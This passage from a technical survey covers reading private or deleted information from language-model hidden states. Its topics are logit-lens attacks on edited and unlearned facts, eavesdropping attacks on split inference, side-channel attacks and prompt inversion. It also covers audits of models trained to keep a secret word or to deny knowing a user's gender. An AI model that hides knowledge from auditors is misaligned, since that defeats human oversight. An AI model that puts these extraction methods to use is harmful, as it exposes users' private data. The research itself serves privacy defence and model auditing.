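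They also rebuilt whole passages without using the code. They took the top token at each step, dropped repeats, and had a smaller model turn the result into readable English. Readings from layer 58 gave much better passages than those from layer 40, and keeping only the confident readings improved the passages further.

This comes close to reading disguised text from the middle layers, but the model wrote the text itself. It had to choose each word before encoding it, so finding the plain word there is less surprising than it would be if the word had been replaced on a user's device. Fang and Marks add that their light training may have left the original English-based processing largely intact, and that a model with a code it developed itself might be harder to read.

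Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, replaced words in the prompt in two ways. One used a fixed code, so every "school" might become "apple". The other replaced the same words with a new random word each time. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether product reviews were positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy under the fixed code and 64.7% under random replacement, so it seems to have learned something about the code. The researchers also used the logit lens to look for signs of this in the middle layers, and describe the trends as "promising, albeit weak". These readings compare the substitute and the original as predictions for the next token, so they can show that the model has learned to expect "apple" where "school" would normally go, but not that "school" reappears after the model reads "apple".

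*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) reports a clearer success with a model trained to work however its 128 characters are swapped for one another. The researchers swapped the letters of a text according to a fixed key and trained a probe to recover the originals. The probe became more accurate as the text got longer and was nearly perfect by the end.

A fixed code gives the model repeated evidence about each substitution. The sanitising methods above draw a new replacement each time a word occurs, as in the random condition of *ICL CIPHERS*, so there is no consistent substitution to learn. The success with fixed codes therefore probably wouldn't carry over to these methods.

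### Why context can't restore a random number

Tong and colleagues' formula also shows what no attack can recover. Suppose a prompt contains a randomly chosen four-digit PIN, and the device replaces it with a random number chosen independently. All 10,000 possible PINs are equally common, equally likely to produce that replacement, and equally compatible with the surrounding words, so each still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the original. An attacker may be able to tell from the context that the missing item is a PIN, but a larger model or a better lens wouldn't help them work out which one.

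A missing word in "The Eiffel Tower is in ____" is different, because the context makes one candidate far more probable than the rest. Names vary in how predictable they are from context. A model could easily restore a president's name from a description of their term in office, but probably not the name of a private patient.

Poor sanitising can make even a random number easier to guess. If the device only moved each digit of the PIN up by one, down by one or not at all, with equal probability, 81 PINs could have produced the result. An attacker may also be able to work out a number from the rest of the prompt, such as the total of a bill whose items are still visible.

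None of this protects a PIN that enters the model undisguised. Its digits directly affect the hidden states, so an attacker can try to reconstruct the exact prompt from those states instead of guessing the PIN from context.

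## Can deleted or withheld answers be read from the middle layers?

A language model can give a wrong answer even when the right one ranks first in a middle layer. In the earlier example of counting "apple", the true count of 10 ranked first at layers 24 and 25, but the model answered 14. Developers can also cause this pattern deliberately by changing a model so that it stops giving an answer it has learned. In both cases, someone reading the middle layers might find an answer that the output doesn't show.

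An observer who doesn't know the answer needs a way to tell which middle-layer token is correct. In the apple example, 4 and 17 also ranked first at some layer, and Venkatesh could identify 10 as correct only because the list was known to contain ten apples. Many experiments on this question also used the known answer at some step.

### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests small models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1".

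The researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each layer to predict the correct count from the hidden state. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, even for words left out of training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had not reached that position.

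The researchers then used the logit lens to follow the gap between the two answers:

$$\Delta_p = p(\text{model's answer}) - p(\text{correct answer})$$

On prompts that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the last layer's attention widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by another 8. Larger models and chat versions showed a similar pattern.

However, the gap can widen even if the correct answer never led. If "1" rises from 20% to 40% while "3" stays at 15%, the gap grows by 20 points. The results are good evidence that the hidden states contain the count and that the last layers favour the wrong answer, but weaker evidence that an observer with a logit lens would see the right count ranked first.

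A probe would be more useful to this observer. Anyone can count the letters in thousands of words, train a probe on those counts and apply it to new words, because the same few answers recur. This wouldn't work for a single deleted phone number, because the observer has no training examples with that number as the answer.

Many wrong answers also have no right answer hidden behind them. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tested four models on short factual questions and found that wrong answers formed the same way as right ones. In near misses, the right answer was already in second place when the wrong one appeared. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips that a model understood from the audio but got wrong from a written caption. The wrong idea was already dominant before the output layer in 85% of these cases, and within the first fifth of the layers in 59%.

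### Facts removed by editing

Model editing changes a few weights so that a model stops giving a particular answer. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested whether the deleted answer could still be found in the middle layers. It mainly used GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, and two editing methods: ROME, which changes one matrix in a single layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers. In the standard test, the edit trained the model to answer "dummy" instead of the fact.

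The deleted answer often appeared among the most probable tokens in a middle layer and then disappeared before the output. Patil and colleagues built two attacks on this observation. Head projection collects the $k$ most probable tokens from each layer in a chosen set $L$, where $D^{(\ell)}$ is the logit lens's distribution at layer $\ell$:

$$C_{\text{head}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\left(D^{(\ell)}\right)$$

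Probability delta collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between one layer and the next:

$$C_{\text{delta}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\left(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\right) \cup \text{bottom-}k\left(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Suppose an edit has removed "Spain" and the lens gives these invented probabilities:

| After layer | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
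| the | 40% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Spain | 2% | 15% | 30% | 4% |
| dummy | 1% | 5% | 15% | 60% |

Taking the top token from each layer gives three candidates: "the", "Spain" and "dummy". Taking the token with the largest rise at each step gives only "Spain" and "dummy", because "the" never rises. The attacker can rule out "dummy", since the model outputs it, which leaves "Spain".

Neither attack uses the answer it is trying to recover. But Patil and colleagues chose which layers to read by testing the attacks on 100 other deleted facts whose answers they knew. The best choice for head projection on GPT-J was four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, and for probability delta it was the two tokens whose probability rose most at each of ten layers. An attacker could probably choose layers in a similar way by deleting known facts from a copy of the model and checking which layers the answers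 still appeared in.

### How many guesses count as success?

Patil and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer is anywhere in a set of $B$ candidates. Over $N$ questions with answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$, the success rate is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

They argue that a list of guesses containing the right answer can be as harmful as the answer alone. An attacker may be able to test each guess, as with passwords, or act on all of them, for example by harassing someone through several possible email addresses. Someone who had asked a company to delete their phone number would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of ten guesses.

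With 20 candidates, the attacks recovered up to 38% of the facts that ROME had removed from GPT-J, and larger sets added little. With only one candidate, the probability delta attack still recovered 18%. An attacker picking at random from a set of 20 that contained the answer 38% of the time would be right in only about 2% of cases, so ranking the candidates makes finding the answer much more likely.

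An attacker can also use what they know about the question to narrow the candidates. If the answer must be a country, they can discard every candidate that isn't one. But they could list 20 countries without looking at the model and would sometimes be right, so the 38% doesn't measure only what the hidden states reveal.

All the answers in these tests were single tokens. To recover a longer answer, the attacker would have to append a guess at the first token and run the model again, because the edited model won't write the correct one itself. Three tokens with 20 candidates each would give 8,000 combinations. An address or a phone number may therefore be much harder to recover than the single-token answers tested here, unless the attacker can tell when each token is correct.

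### Hiding the answer in the middle layers too

Patil and colleagues also tried edits that target the middle layers directly. The most effective, the max-entropy defence, makes the lens's distribution as even as possible across the vocabulary at a chosen set of layers:

$$\max\; -\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{v} D^{(\ell)}_v \log D^{(\ell)}_v$$

In GPT-J, they applied it to layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which are the layers that the attacks used plus all the later ones. These are the success rates for probability delta with 20 candidates on CounterFact, a set of simple factual statements:

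| What the edit trains the model to do | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 38% | 73% |
| Make the true answer improbable | 25% | 46% |
| Give a particular false answer | 99.8% | 99% |
| Keep the true answer out of the lens's top tokens | 20% | 38% |
| Make the lens's readings even (max-entropy) | 2% | 39% |

The max-entropy defence worked very well with ROME but much less well with MEMIT. On a second set of questions, head projection recovered 89% of the facts when MEMIT had trained GPT-J to answer "dummy". Keeping the answer out of the top tokens reduced head projection's success rate against ROME to 4%, but probability delta still succeeded 20% of the time, because a token's probability can rise and fall sharply without the token ever being among the top ones.

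Even the best result doesn't show that the fact is gone. After applying the max-entropy defence with ROME, Patil and colleagues could still get the answer in 28% of cases by rephrasing the question and sampling 20 replies, compared with 29% without the defence. The defence made the fact hard to read for one wording of the question, but the model could still produce it for others. A trained lens may also find information where the logit lens gives a flat reading.

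*REVS* (2024) instead edits individual neurons until the sensitive token drops to a chosen rank. Against logit-lens attacks with 100 candidates, its resistance score was 99 out of 100 in one test and 81 in another. Allowing 100 candidates makes these tests stricter than one that allows 20.

### When an edited fact comes back

A replaced fact can return in the output itself. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, changed facts in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct so that it gave a new answer when asked directly. When they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question, models edited with two recent methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, went back to the old answer in 70% and 73% of cases.

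An attacker who didn't know the old answer couldn't have written these prompts. Xie and colleagues also built the test set from facts for which such prompts had already worked against other editing methods, so the rates don't apply to edits in general.

Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the old answer came from in edited models. In the early layers, at the last token of the subject's name, the old answer ranked below the new one. In later layers, a few attention heads added the old answer at the end of the prompt. When the researchers switched these heads off in a model edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The later layers brought the old answer back in this case, so an old answer doesn't always peak in a middle layer and then fade.

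Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into separate directions and kept the 5% that did most to raise the old answer. For one head in the last layer, the lens's top five tokens for these directions included the old answer in 63% of cases and the new one in 2%. But they used the old answer to choose both the heads and the directions. LLaMA3-8B has 1,024 heads, so an observer who didn't know the old answer and took the top five tokens from every head could end up with 5,120 candidates.

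### Unlearning whole subjects

Unlearning usually aims to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as information that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers often test it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, retrained one layer of Yi-6B-Chat to turn its hidden states for hazardous text away from their usual directions. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.4% to 27.7%. When they applied the logit lens to the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, accuracy stayed close to the unlearned model's score and far below the original's.

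Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found that whether answers could be read from Zephyr-7B's middle layers depended on the training method. One method adds a fixed direction, such as one associated with truthful answers, to the hidden states for hazardous text, and another removes such a direction. At each layer, they applied the lens to the hidden state at the end of the question and took whichever of A, B, C and D scored highest as the answer. The lens recovered answers from the middle layers of models trained by removing a direction, but not from any layer of models trained by adding one.

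The models that leaked had also forgotten less. Without any attack, they scored 38.8% to 60.5% on the biology questions, compared with 26.2% to 29.7% for the models that resisted. So these results don't show that removing a direction necessarily hides knowledge less well.

Candidate sets are useless for multiple-choice questions like these, because a set of all four letters always contains the right one. If ten layers each showed a random letter, the right letter would appear at least once 94% of the time. An observer therefore has to know which layer to trust. They could test each layer on hazardous questions whose answers they already knew, and use the best layer for the others.

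Knowledge may still be in the weights even when accuracy is low at every layer. Dang and colleagues explain that these methods alter the same hidden states that the lens decodes, so the lens can fail even if the model hasn't lost the information. They acknowledge that their own methods may not erase it. The same doubt applies to the *FALCON* readings, since that method also redirects hidden states.

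Whether deleted answers can still be read from the middle layers depends partly on which layer the unlearning targets. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the logit lens to measure the probability of correct answers at intermediate layers. Unlearning at layers 9 and 16 reduced it to 1.5% for English and 1.2% for Hindi, while unlearning at layer 30 left it almost unchanged. Unlearning at layer 2 also damaged knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep, cutting the probability of correct answers about it in Hindi from 30% to 3.5%.

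The result for layer 30 occurs because training only that layer's weights leaves every earlier hidden state unchanged, along with anything an observer can read there. But changing an earlier layer doesn't always remove the answers. After ROME edited layer 6 of GPT-J, the deleted answers still appeared in layers 17 to 21.

*TULIP* (2026) therefore uses the logit lens to choose the layer for each input. In its tests, the logit lens located the right boundary more accurately than the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens. These tests used the score of the token to be forgotten, a token known to the developer but not to an attacker.

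### Models trained to keep a secret word

Auditors, who check models for hidden knowledge or aims, face the same problem as attackers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a different secret word without ever saying it. The word never appeared in that version's training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. In the version whose secret was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability around layers 30 to 37, often at ordinary tokens such as "a" and "the".

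To find the word automatically, Cywiński and colleagues read layer 32 at all $T$ positions in a reply $y$. They averaged each token's probability over the reply, excluded tokens that the model had written, and picked the highest:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{v \notin y}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D^{(32)}_t(v)$$

Averaging helps because the secret influences the whole reply, while an ordinary next-word candidate may be probable at only one position. Someone can apply the rule without knowing the secret word, but they must know that there is one and that the model avoids saying it. Cywiński and colleagues had also chosen layer 32 because secret words often appeared there.

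They collected ten replies from each model:

| Method | Secret found in at least one reply | Most common guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 25% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 20% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 80% |

The 75% figure allows up to 50 candidates, five tokens from each of ten replies. An auditor who can't check them would have to choose one, and the most common guess was right for at most a quarter of the models. Just reading the hints worked much better. Cywiński and colleagues don't expect this to hold in harder cases, such as a model that conceals a goal, because such a model wouldn't be trying to give useful clues.

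In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the lens's top tokens to a smaller model and asked it to guess the secret. One of the models they tested tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. In examples the researchers call cherry-picked, words related to that gender appeared in a middle layer while the model denied knowing it. The researchers had mixed at least ten times as much unrelated text into the training data so that the secret wouldn't stand out unrealistically in the hidden states.

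The lens's tokens consistently helped the smaller model guess the secret. But the smaller model was also told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it only had to choose between two answers. Writing the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting that model continue worked better than the lens. An auditor or attacker who can do this may therefore not need the middle layers.

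### Reasoning written in a cipher

A hidden line of reasoning gives an observer more clues than a single secret word, because its words have to fit together. The model that Fang and Marks trained to reason in ROT-13 answered 50 multi-step questions. One was to name the capital of the state where the 2009 US secretary of state was born. The model had to work out in ROT-13 that the person was Hillary Clinton and the state was Illinois, and then write "Springfield" in plain English.

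Their decoding method keeps a layer-58 token only if its score passes a threshold, which picks out likely words without using the cipher or the original text. But they had found layer 58 by comparing each layer's readings with the correct translation. An observer facing an unknown code would have to find a suitable layer some other way. The observer might not need the exact layer, since averaging layers 54 to 62 worked about as well as layer 58 alone, but layer 40 was too early.

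The small model that tidies up the tokens could write a plausible paragraph from poor ones, so a fluent reconstruction may still be wrong. Fang and Marks therefore had a larger model compare each reconstruction with the true reasoning, and they used the scores for mismatched pairs as a baseline. An auditor without the true reasoning couldn't make this comparison, but could check whether the reconstruction leads to the model's final answer. If that answer is "Springfield", for example, a passage that mentions Clinton and Illinois fits, but one about Hamilton and New York doesn't.

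## Can the model's reply be recovered without its last layers?

Someone eavesdropping on another person's conversation may have only the hidden states that pass through a server, whereas someone looking for a deleted fact can run the whole model on their own machine. Whether the eavesdropper can read the reply depends partly on who runs the last layers.

In a two-way split, the server runs the last layers and picks each token, so Fan, Wang and colleagues treat only the prompt as private. *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for split models, recommends a three-way split, with the head and tail on the user's device, when the reply needs protection too. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the three-way split doubles the data exchanged in each training step.

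### Finishing the computation with a public tail

The server can't see the user's tail, but it may have a close copy. The company running the server usually has the original model, including its last layers, and fine-tuning on private data tends to change those layers only a little. In an attack called model completion, the server feeds the body's output $T$ into the original tail $\bar M_t$ and takes the result as its estimate of the reply:

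$$\hat Y = \bar M_t(T)$$

In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu and colleagues tested this on Llama3.2-3B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the models on questions about company filings, medical questions and general instructions. The user kept four layers at each end, so the server had access to the hidden states after layer 24 of 28 or layer 28 of 32, depending on the model. They ran the attacks on 200 random test samples and scored the results with BLEU, which compares short runs of words in two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match.

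Model completion scored between 0.47 and 0.86 on replies. BLEU usually averages the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words. If a share $a$ of the words is right and the errors are independent, then roughly

$$\mathrm{BLEU} \approx (a \cdot a^2 \cdot a^3 \cdot a^4)^{1/4} = a^{2.5}$$

By this estimate, a score of 0.47 means about 74% of the words are right, and 0.86 means about 94%. Medical replies had the lowest scores, at 0.47 to 0.52. The method scored almost zero on prompts, presumably because it recovers what the model predicts, and a user's own words are hard to predict.

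In an earlier test on smaller models, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025, *DualGuard*) connected the public tail to the fine-tuned bodies of GPT2-large, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. Its predictions scored 65% to 89% on ROUGE-L, which measured how closely they matched the users' training text. The user's own tail scored only slightly higher. With Llama3.2-1B, the public tail scored 82.6% on maths problems and the user's tail 84.4%. On code, the scores were 87.0% and 87.1%.

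These scores probably understate the risk to a generated reply. Even the user's own tail can't predict all of the training text, so the public tail is unlikely to score perfectly. But the user's tail produced all the tokens in a generated reply, and a close copy of that tail can reproduce most of them.

### Each generated token returns as input

Model completion fails when the public tail ranks a different token first than the user's tail does, or when the device samples a token other than the top one. For example, if the user's tail gives "Rome" 60% and "Paris" 40%, the device could sample "Paris" while the attacker's copy still ranks "Rome" first.

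But the device must then feed "Paris" into the head to generate the next token. The head's output at that position starts from the embedding of "Paris", and the device sends that output to the server. An attacker with the original head can run both candidates through it and check which result is closer to the hidden state the server received. The attacker can check every token this way except the last one in the reply, which the device never feeds back into the head.

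Training has a similar leak. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) explains that the correct outputs used in training are the input text shifted by one token, so anyone who recovers either one has nearly all of the other. For text generation, Gu and colleagues used only part of BiSR, the attack introduced in that paper. They used the part that works on the head's output, because generation produces no gradients (the signals used to adjust weights during training).

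Their own attack, PIDI, combines the two traces of each token:

1. Model completion gives a first estimate of the reply.
2. A small model, trained on 50 sample texts, estimates the prompt from the head's output.
3. The attacker runs the combined text through the original head and adjusts its embeddings until the result matches the hidden states that the server received.

If $E$ stands for the embeddings, $\bar M_h$ for the original head and $H$ for the hidden states received, the third step looks for

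$$E^* = \arg\min_E \lVert \bar M_h(E) - H \rVert$$

Long texts make this search difficult, so PIDI works through the text in patches of 50 tokens. It finishes each patch before starting the next, which is possible because later tokens can't change earlier hidden states. It then adjusts the embeddings for the whole text once more and converts them back into tokens.

These are the BLEU scores for replies, with the range across the three models:

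| Attack | Company filings | Medical questions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model completion | 0.80–0.86 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.65–0.81 |
| BiSR, using only the head's output | 0.41–0.58 | 0.20–0.76 | 0.04–0.54 |
| Model completion, then matching the head's output | 0.84–0.86 | 0.53–0.85 | 0.82–0.94 |
| PIDI | 0.89–0.91 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.90–0.98 |

The second row shows that an attacker can recover some replies without using the body's output, although the results vary widely. The third row shows that the head's output can correct errors that model completion leaves. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, matching the head's output raised the score from 0.49 to 0.85 for medical replies but made no difference for replies about company filings.

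Gu and colleagues attribute the errors in model completion both to differences between the tails and to sampling, but these scores don't measure how much each contributes.

PIDI had the highest combined score for prompts and replies in eight of the nine tests, but it was not always best on replies alone. On Qwen2.5-7B's medical replies, it scored 0.66, while the simpler attack scored 0.85. Working in patches helps more with prompts than with replies. With Llama3.2-3B, adjusting the whole text at once recovered replies slightly better than working in patches on all three datasets.

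The 50 sample texts came from the user's own training set, which a real server might not have. Having them helps the attacker recover the prompt more than the reply, because model completion needs no sample texts. Gu and colleagues found that PIDI's final scores stayed fairly stable with fewer samples, as long as the attacker had at least a few.

### Keeping more layers on the device

A user could try to protect the reply by keeping more layers. Gu and colleagues tested this against PIDI with Llama3.2-3B and the questions about company filings:

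| Layers kept at each end | Reply recovery (BLEU) | Prompt recovery (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.946 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 0.891 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.726 |
| 6 | 0.828 | 0.623 |

Keeping six layers at each end means running 12 of the model's 28 layers on the device, which removes much of the reason for using a server. The attacker still recovers most of the reply. Prompt recovery falls much further, probably because the attacker has to work backwards through the first layers to recover the prompt but can run the last layers forwards to recover the reply.

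The test lengthened the head and the tail together, so it can't show which change protected the reply. With a longer tail, private training changes more layers, which makes the public copy less accurate, and a longer head makes the remaining errors harder to correct.

### Did the attack need the token to appear early?

Model completion runs the missing layers, so it can recover the reply even when the logit lens shows the wrong token. These results therefore don't show that the reply was readable in the hidden states the server had access to.

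In the earlier example with the swapped numbers, the lens showed "the" at layer 2, but the model answered "Paris". If the user kept layer 3, a server with a copy of that layer would also get "Paris".

If the attacker had an exact copy of the user's tail and decoding was greedy, model completion would recover every token wherever the model was split, because the attacker would be repeating the user's own calculation. The user gets some protection when the copy is imperfect, and Gu and colleagues' own defence, ADMI, works partly by training the user's tail to differ from the public one.

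A comparison with the earlier results for Qwen3-8B also suggests that the attack doesn't depend on early tokens. When Guan and colleagues applied the logit lens to that model, the agreement rate was 63.4% three layers before the end and 12.8% six layers before it. Over the same range of kept layers, PIDI's reply score fell only from 0.946 to 0.828, or from about 98% to 93% of words by the rough conversion above. The models and tasks differ, and PIDI also used the head's output, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But if PIDI could recover only the tokens that a logit lens can read, its score would probably have fallen much more.

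Whether tokens appear early therefore matters mainly to an attacker who has no usable copy of the tail. This could happen if a company ran the body of an unpublished model on a rented server and kept both ends to itself, or if private training had changed the tail so much that the public version no longer worked.

### What could an attacker read without the tail?

This attacker would need another way to turn hidden states into words, because the logit lens requires the unembedding matrix, which is part of the tail. In models such as Gemma, the input embeddings use the same matrix, so a copy of the head would be enough. Otherwise, an attacker with the head and body could run public text through them and train a probe to replace the missing layers by predicting each next token from the body's output.

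As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how much of a generated reply such an attacker could recover from a three-way split. A clear test would compare the tokens the user received with those read from the body's output alone. It would have to exclude the head's output because the attacker could otherwise recover the same tokens when they returned as input.

Several related studies measure something other than recovery of the model's reply. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained at each possible split in three sizes of GPT-2 to recover the token the model has just read. These probes become less successful with depth and do worst at the deepest split. A probe for the next token might well improve with depth, since hidden states tend to shift from representing the current token towards representing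 the next one.

The accuracy figures in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) are also for input tokens, even though its system splits a model between home and cloud and exposes hidden states just two layers from the end. In the main tests of *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) also reconstruct the model's input text.

In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) reviewed an experiment that accidentally tested next-token prediction. It was supposed to recover the current token from each hidden state, but an indexing mistake paired each state with the following token. The probes' high scores in control tests therefore showed that they could predict something about the next token, but did not measure whether an attacker could recover the current one.

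In a later experiment, Politis and Pappas set out to predict the next byte, a unit of stored text that is often a single letter. Their probes only had to assign it to one of five classes. Accuracy was about 10 to 11 percentage points above the baseline in all seven set-ups, even though each included a defence. This is good evidence that the messages contained information about the text to come. But choosing among five classes is far easier than choosing among the tens of thousands of tokens in a typical vocabulary, so the result gives little indication of whether an attacker could read a sentence.

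Two studies described earlier are more encouraging for an attacker. Fang and Marks rebuilt whole passages without running the later layers, but they used the model's unembedding matrix and scored meaning rather than exact words. Li and colleagues added a drafting layer to Vicuna 7B, and the full model accepted most of the layer's single-token drafts. An eavesdropper's probe could work in much the same way, but nobody tested the drafting layer as an attack on a split model.

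An attacker without the last layers could therefore probably read a substantial part of many replies, especially if the user kept only a few layers, but exactly how much is unknown. The missing words could also be the most sensitive, because the first token of a name or fact tends to become the top prediction in a later layer than common words do.

### Estimating a hidden state from physical emissions

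Some attackers receive no hidden states and have to estimate them. A processor running a model gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with its calculations. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded these signals close to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while it ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The whole model was on the device, so there was no network traffic to intercept.

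The researchers targeted the calculation that multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix. This happens after all 16 layers have run, so the attack doesn't depend on a token appearing in a middle layer.

They first trained a classifier to recognise 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". It identified the word correctly in 97.2% of new recordings. They then trained another model to estimate the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden state, and multiplied the estimate by the public unembedding matrix to rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary:

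| Words tested | Correct token ranked first | Correct token in top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 words used in training | 94.3% | – | 1 |
| 25 words left out of training | 0% | 67.0% | 54 |

The two rows come from different versions of the model, and the researchers had adjusted the second to work better on new words. Even so, the correct token was never in the top five for these words. A top-100 list is too long to reveal a reply word by word, but it can reveal the subject. With one version, for example, recordings of the unseen word "clinic" produced related tokens such as "doctor" and "patient".

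The attack also needed many recordings per word. With 250, the estimated hidden states never gave the correct token, even for words used in training. Accuracy rose to 64.6% with 500 and 94.3% with 2,000. The simpler classifier reached 89.0% with 250.

Alhalawani and colleagues also used the estimated hidden states to reconstruct prompts. In 1,024 tests, the reconstruction contained the prompt's keyword 88.7% of the time. But every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, and the recording came from when the model was about to produce the keyword. Because the keyword was also the next token of the reply, the result is weak evidence that an attacker could recover a word that appeared only in the prompt.

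The researchers also made the attack easier by keeping the processor at a fixed speed and using a timing signal from the device, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to line up their recordings. They suggest ways to work without these aids, but expect that graphics processors, which run many calculations at once, could be harder to attack.

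## Can the prompt be rebuilt from middle-layer states?

An attacker who has a model's weights and its hidden state at every position can often recover the prompt exactly, even from layers where no lens shows the user's words. In the earlier Gemma-2-2B example, the hidden state at "chord" no longer decoded to that word after layer 9. Yet in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered all 1,000 of their test prompts perfectly from the last layer of a chat version of the same model.

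The method was to guess a token, run it through the model and check whether the result matched the observed hidden state, rather than to decode that state. This works as long as different tokens lead to different states, whether or not a lens can read them.

Attackers can rebuild prompts in three main ways, which differ in what the attacker needs:

| Approach | Model weights | Hidden states | Other needs |
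|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: test candidate tokens one by one | Yes, up to the observed layer | Every position | Many runs of those layers |
| Optimisation: adjust embeddings until the states match | Yes, or those of a close relative | Every position | Sometimes a second language model |
| Trained inverter: learn to turn states into text | No | Every position, or only the last | Many texts with their hidden states |

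### Does the model erase the words it has read?

Some earlier evidence suggested that models discard the exact words. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes quickly lost the ability to read either "Wars" or "Star" in the early layers. The same happened at the end of ordinary words that span several tokens, such as "northeastern" ("n", "ort", "he" and "astern" in Llama-2), but not at other kinds of token.

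Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest it happens when a model combines several tokens into one unit of meaning. But they showed only that a linear probe can no longer identify the token. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, trained a six-layer nonlinear classifier for a similar task. It identified more than 90% of prompt tokens at every depth they tested in four models.

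About 30% of the tokens in Feucht and colleagues' Wikipedia sample were the final tokens of multi-token words. If models lost the information at those positions, a classifier could not easily reach 90%. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that "erased" tokens remain in the state in a form that linear probes miss.

### Why different prompts give different states

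Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a much stronger result. A function is injective if two different inputs never give the same output. Their theorem states that, with probability one, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last position:

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

Here $r(s;\theta_T)$ is the last hidden state for prompt $s$, and $\theta_T$ is the weights after $T$ training steps. The theorem assumes that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and run for a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model's components must be smooth in a strict mathematical sense, which rules out rounding and activation functions with sharp corners.

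The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are smooth, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The first case is impossible because some weights give them different states, for example by making the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. A training step can bend and stretch the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so the result still holds after training.

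Someone could deliberately build an exception to the theorem by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't specify how far apart two states will be, and it assumes exact numbers, while computers round them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries, which allow $2^{65{,}536}$ different states when stored at 16 bits each. Above about 3,860 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states, so some long prompts must share a last state. Nearly all of these prompts would be random strings that nobody would type.

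Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Part of this increase may reflect scale, because hidden-state vectors tend to get longer with depth. Still, there is no sign that deeper layers give different prompts the same state.

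### Matching one token at a time

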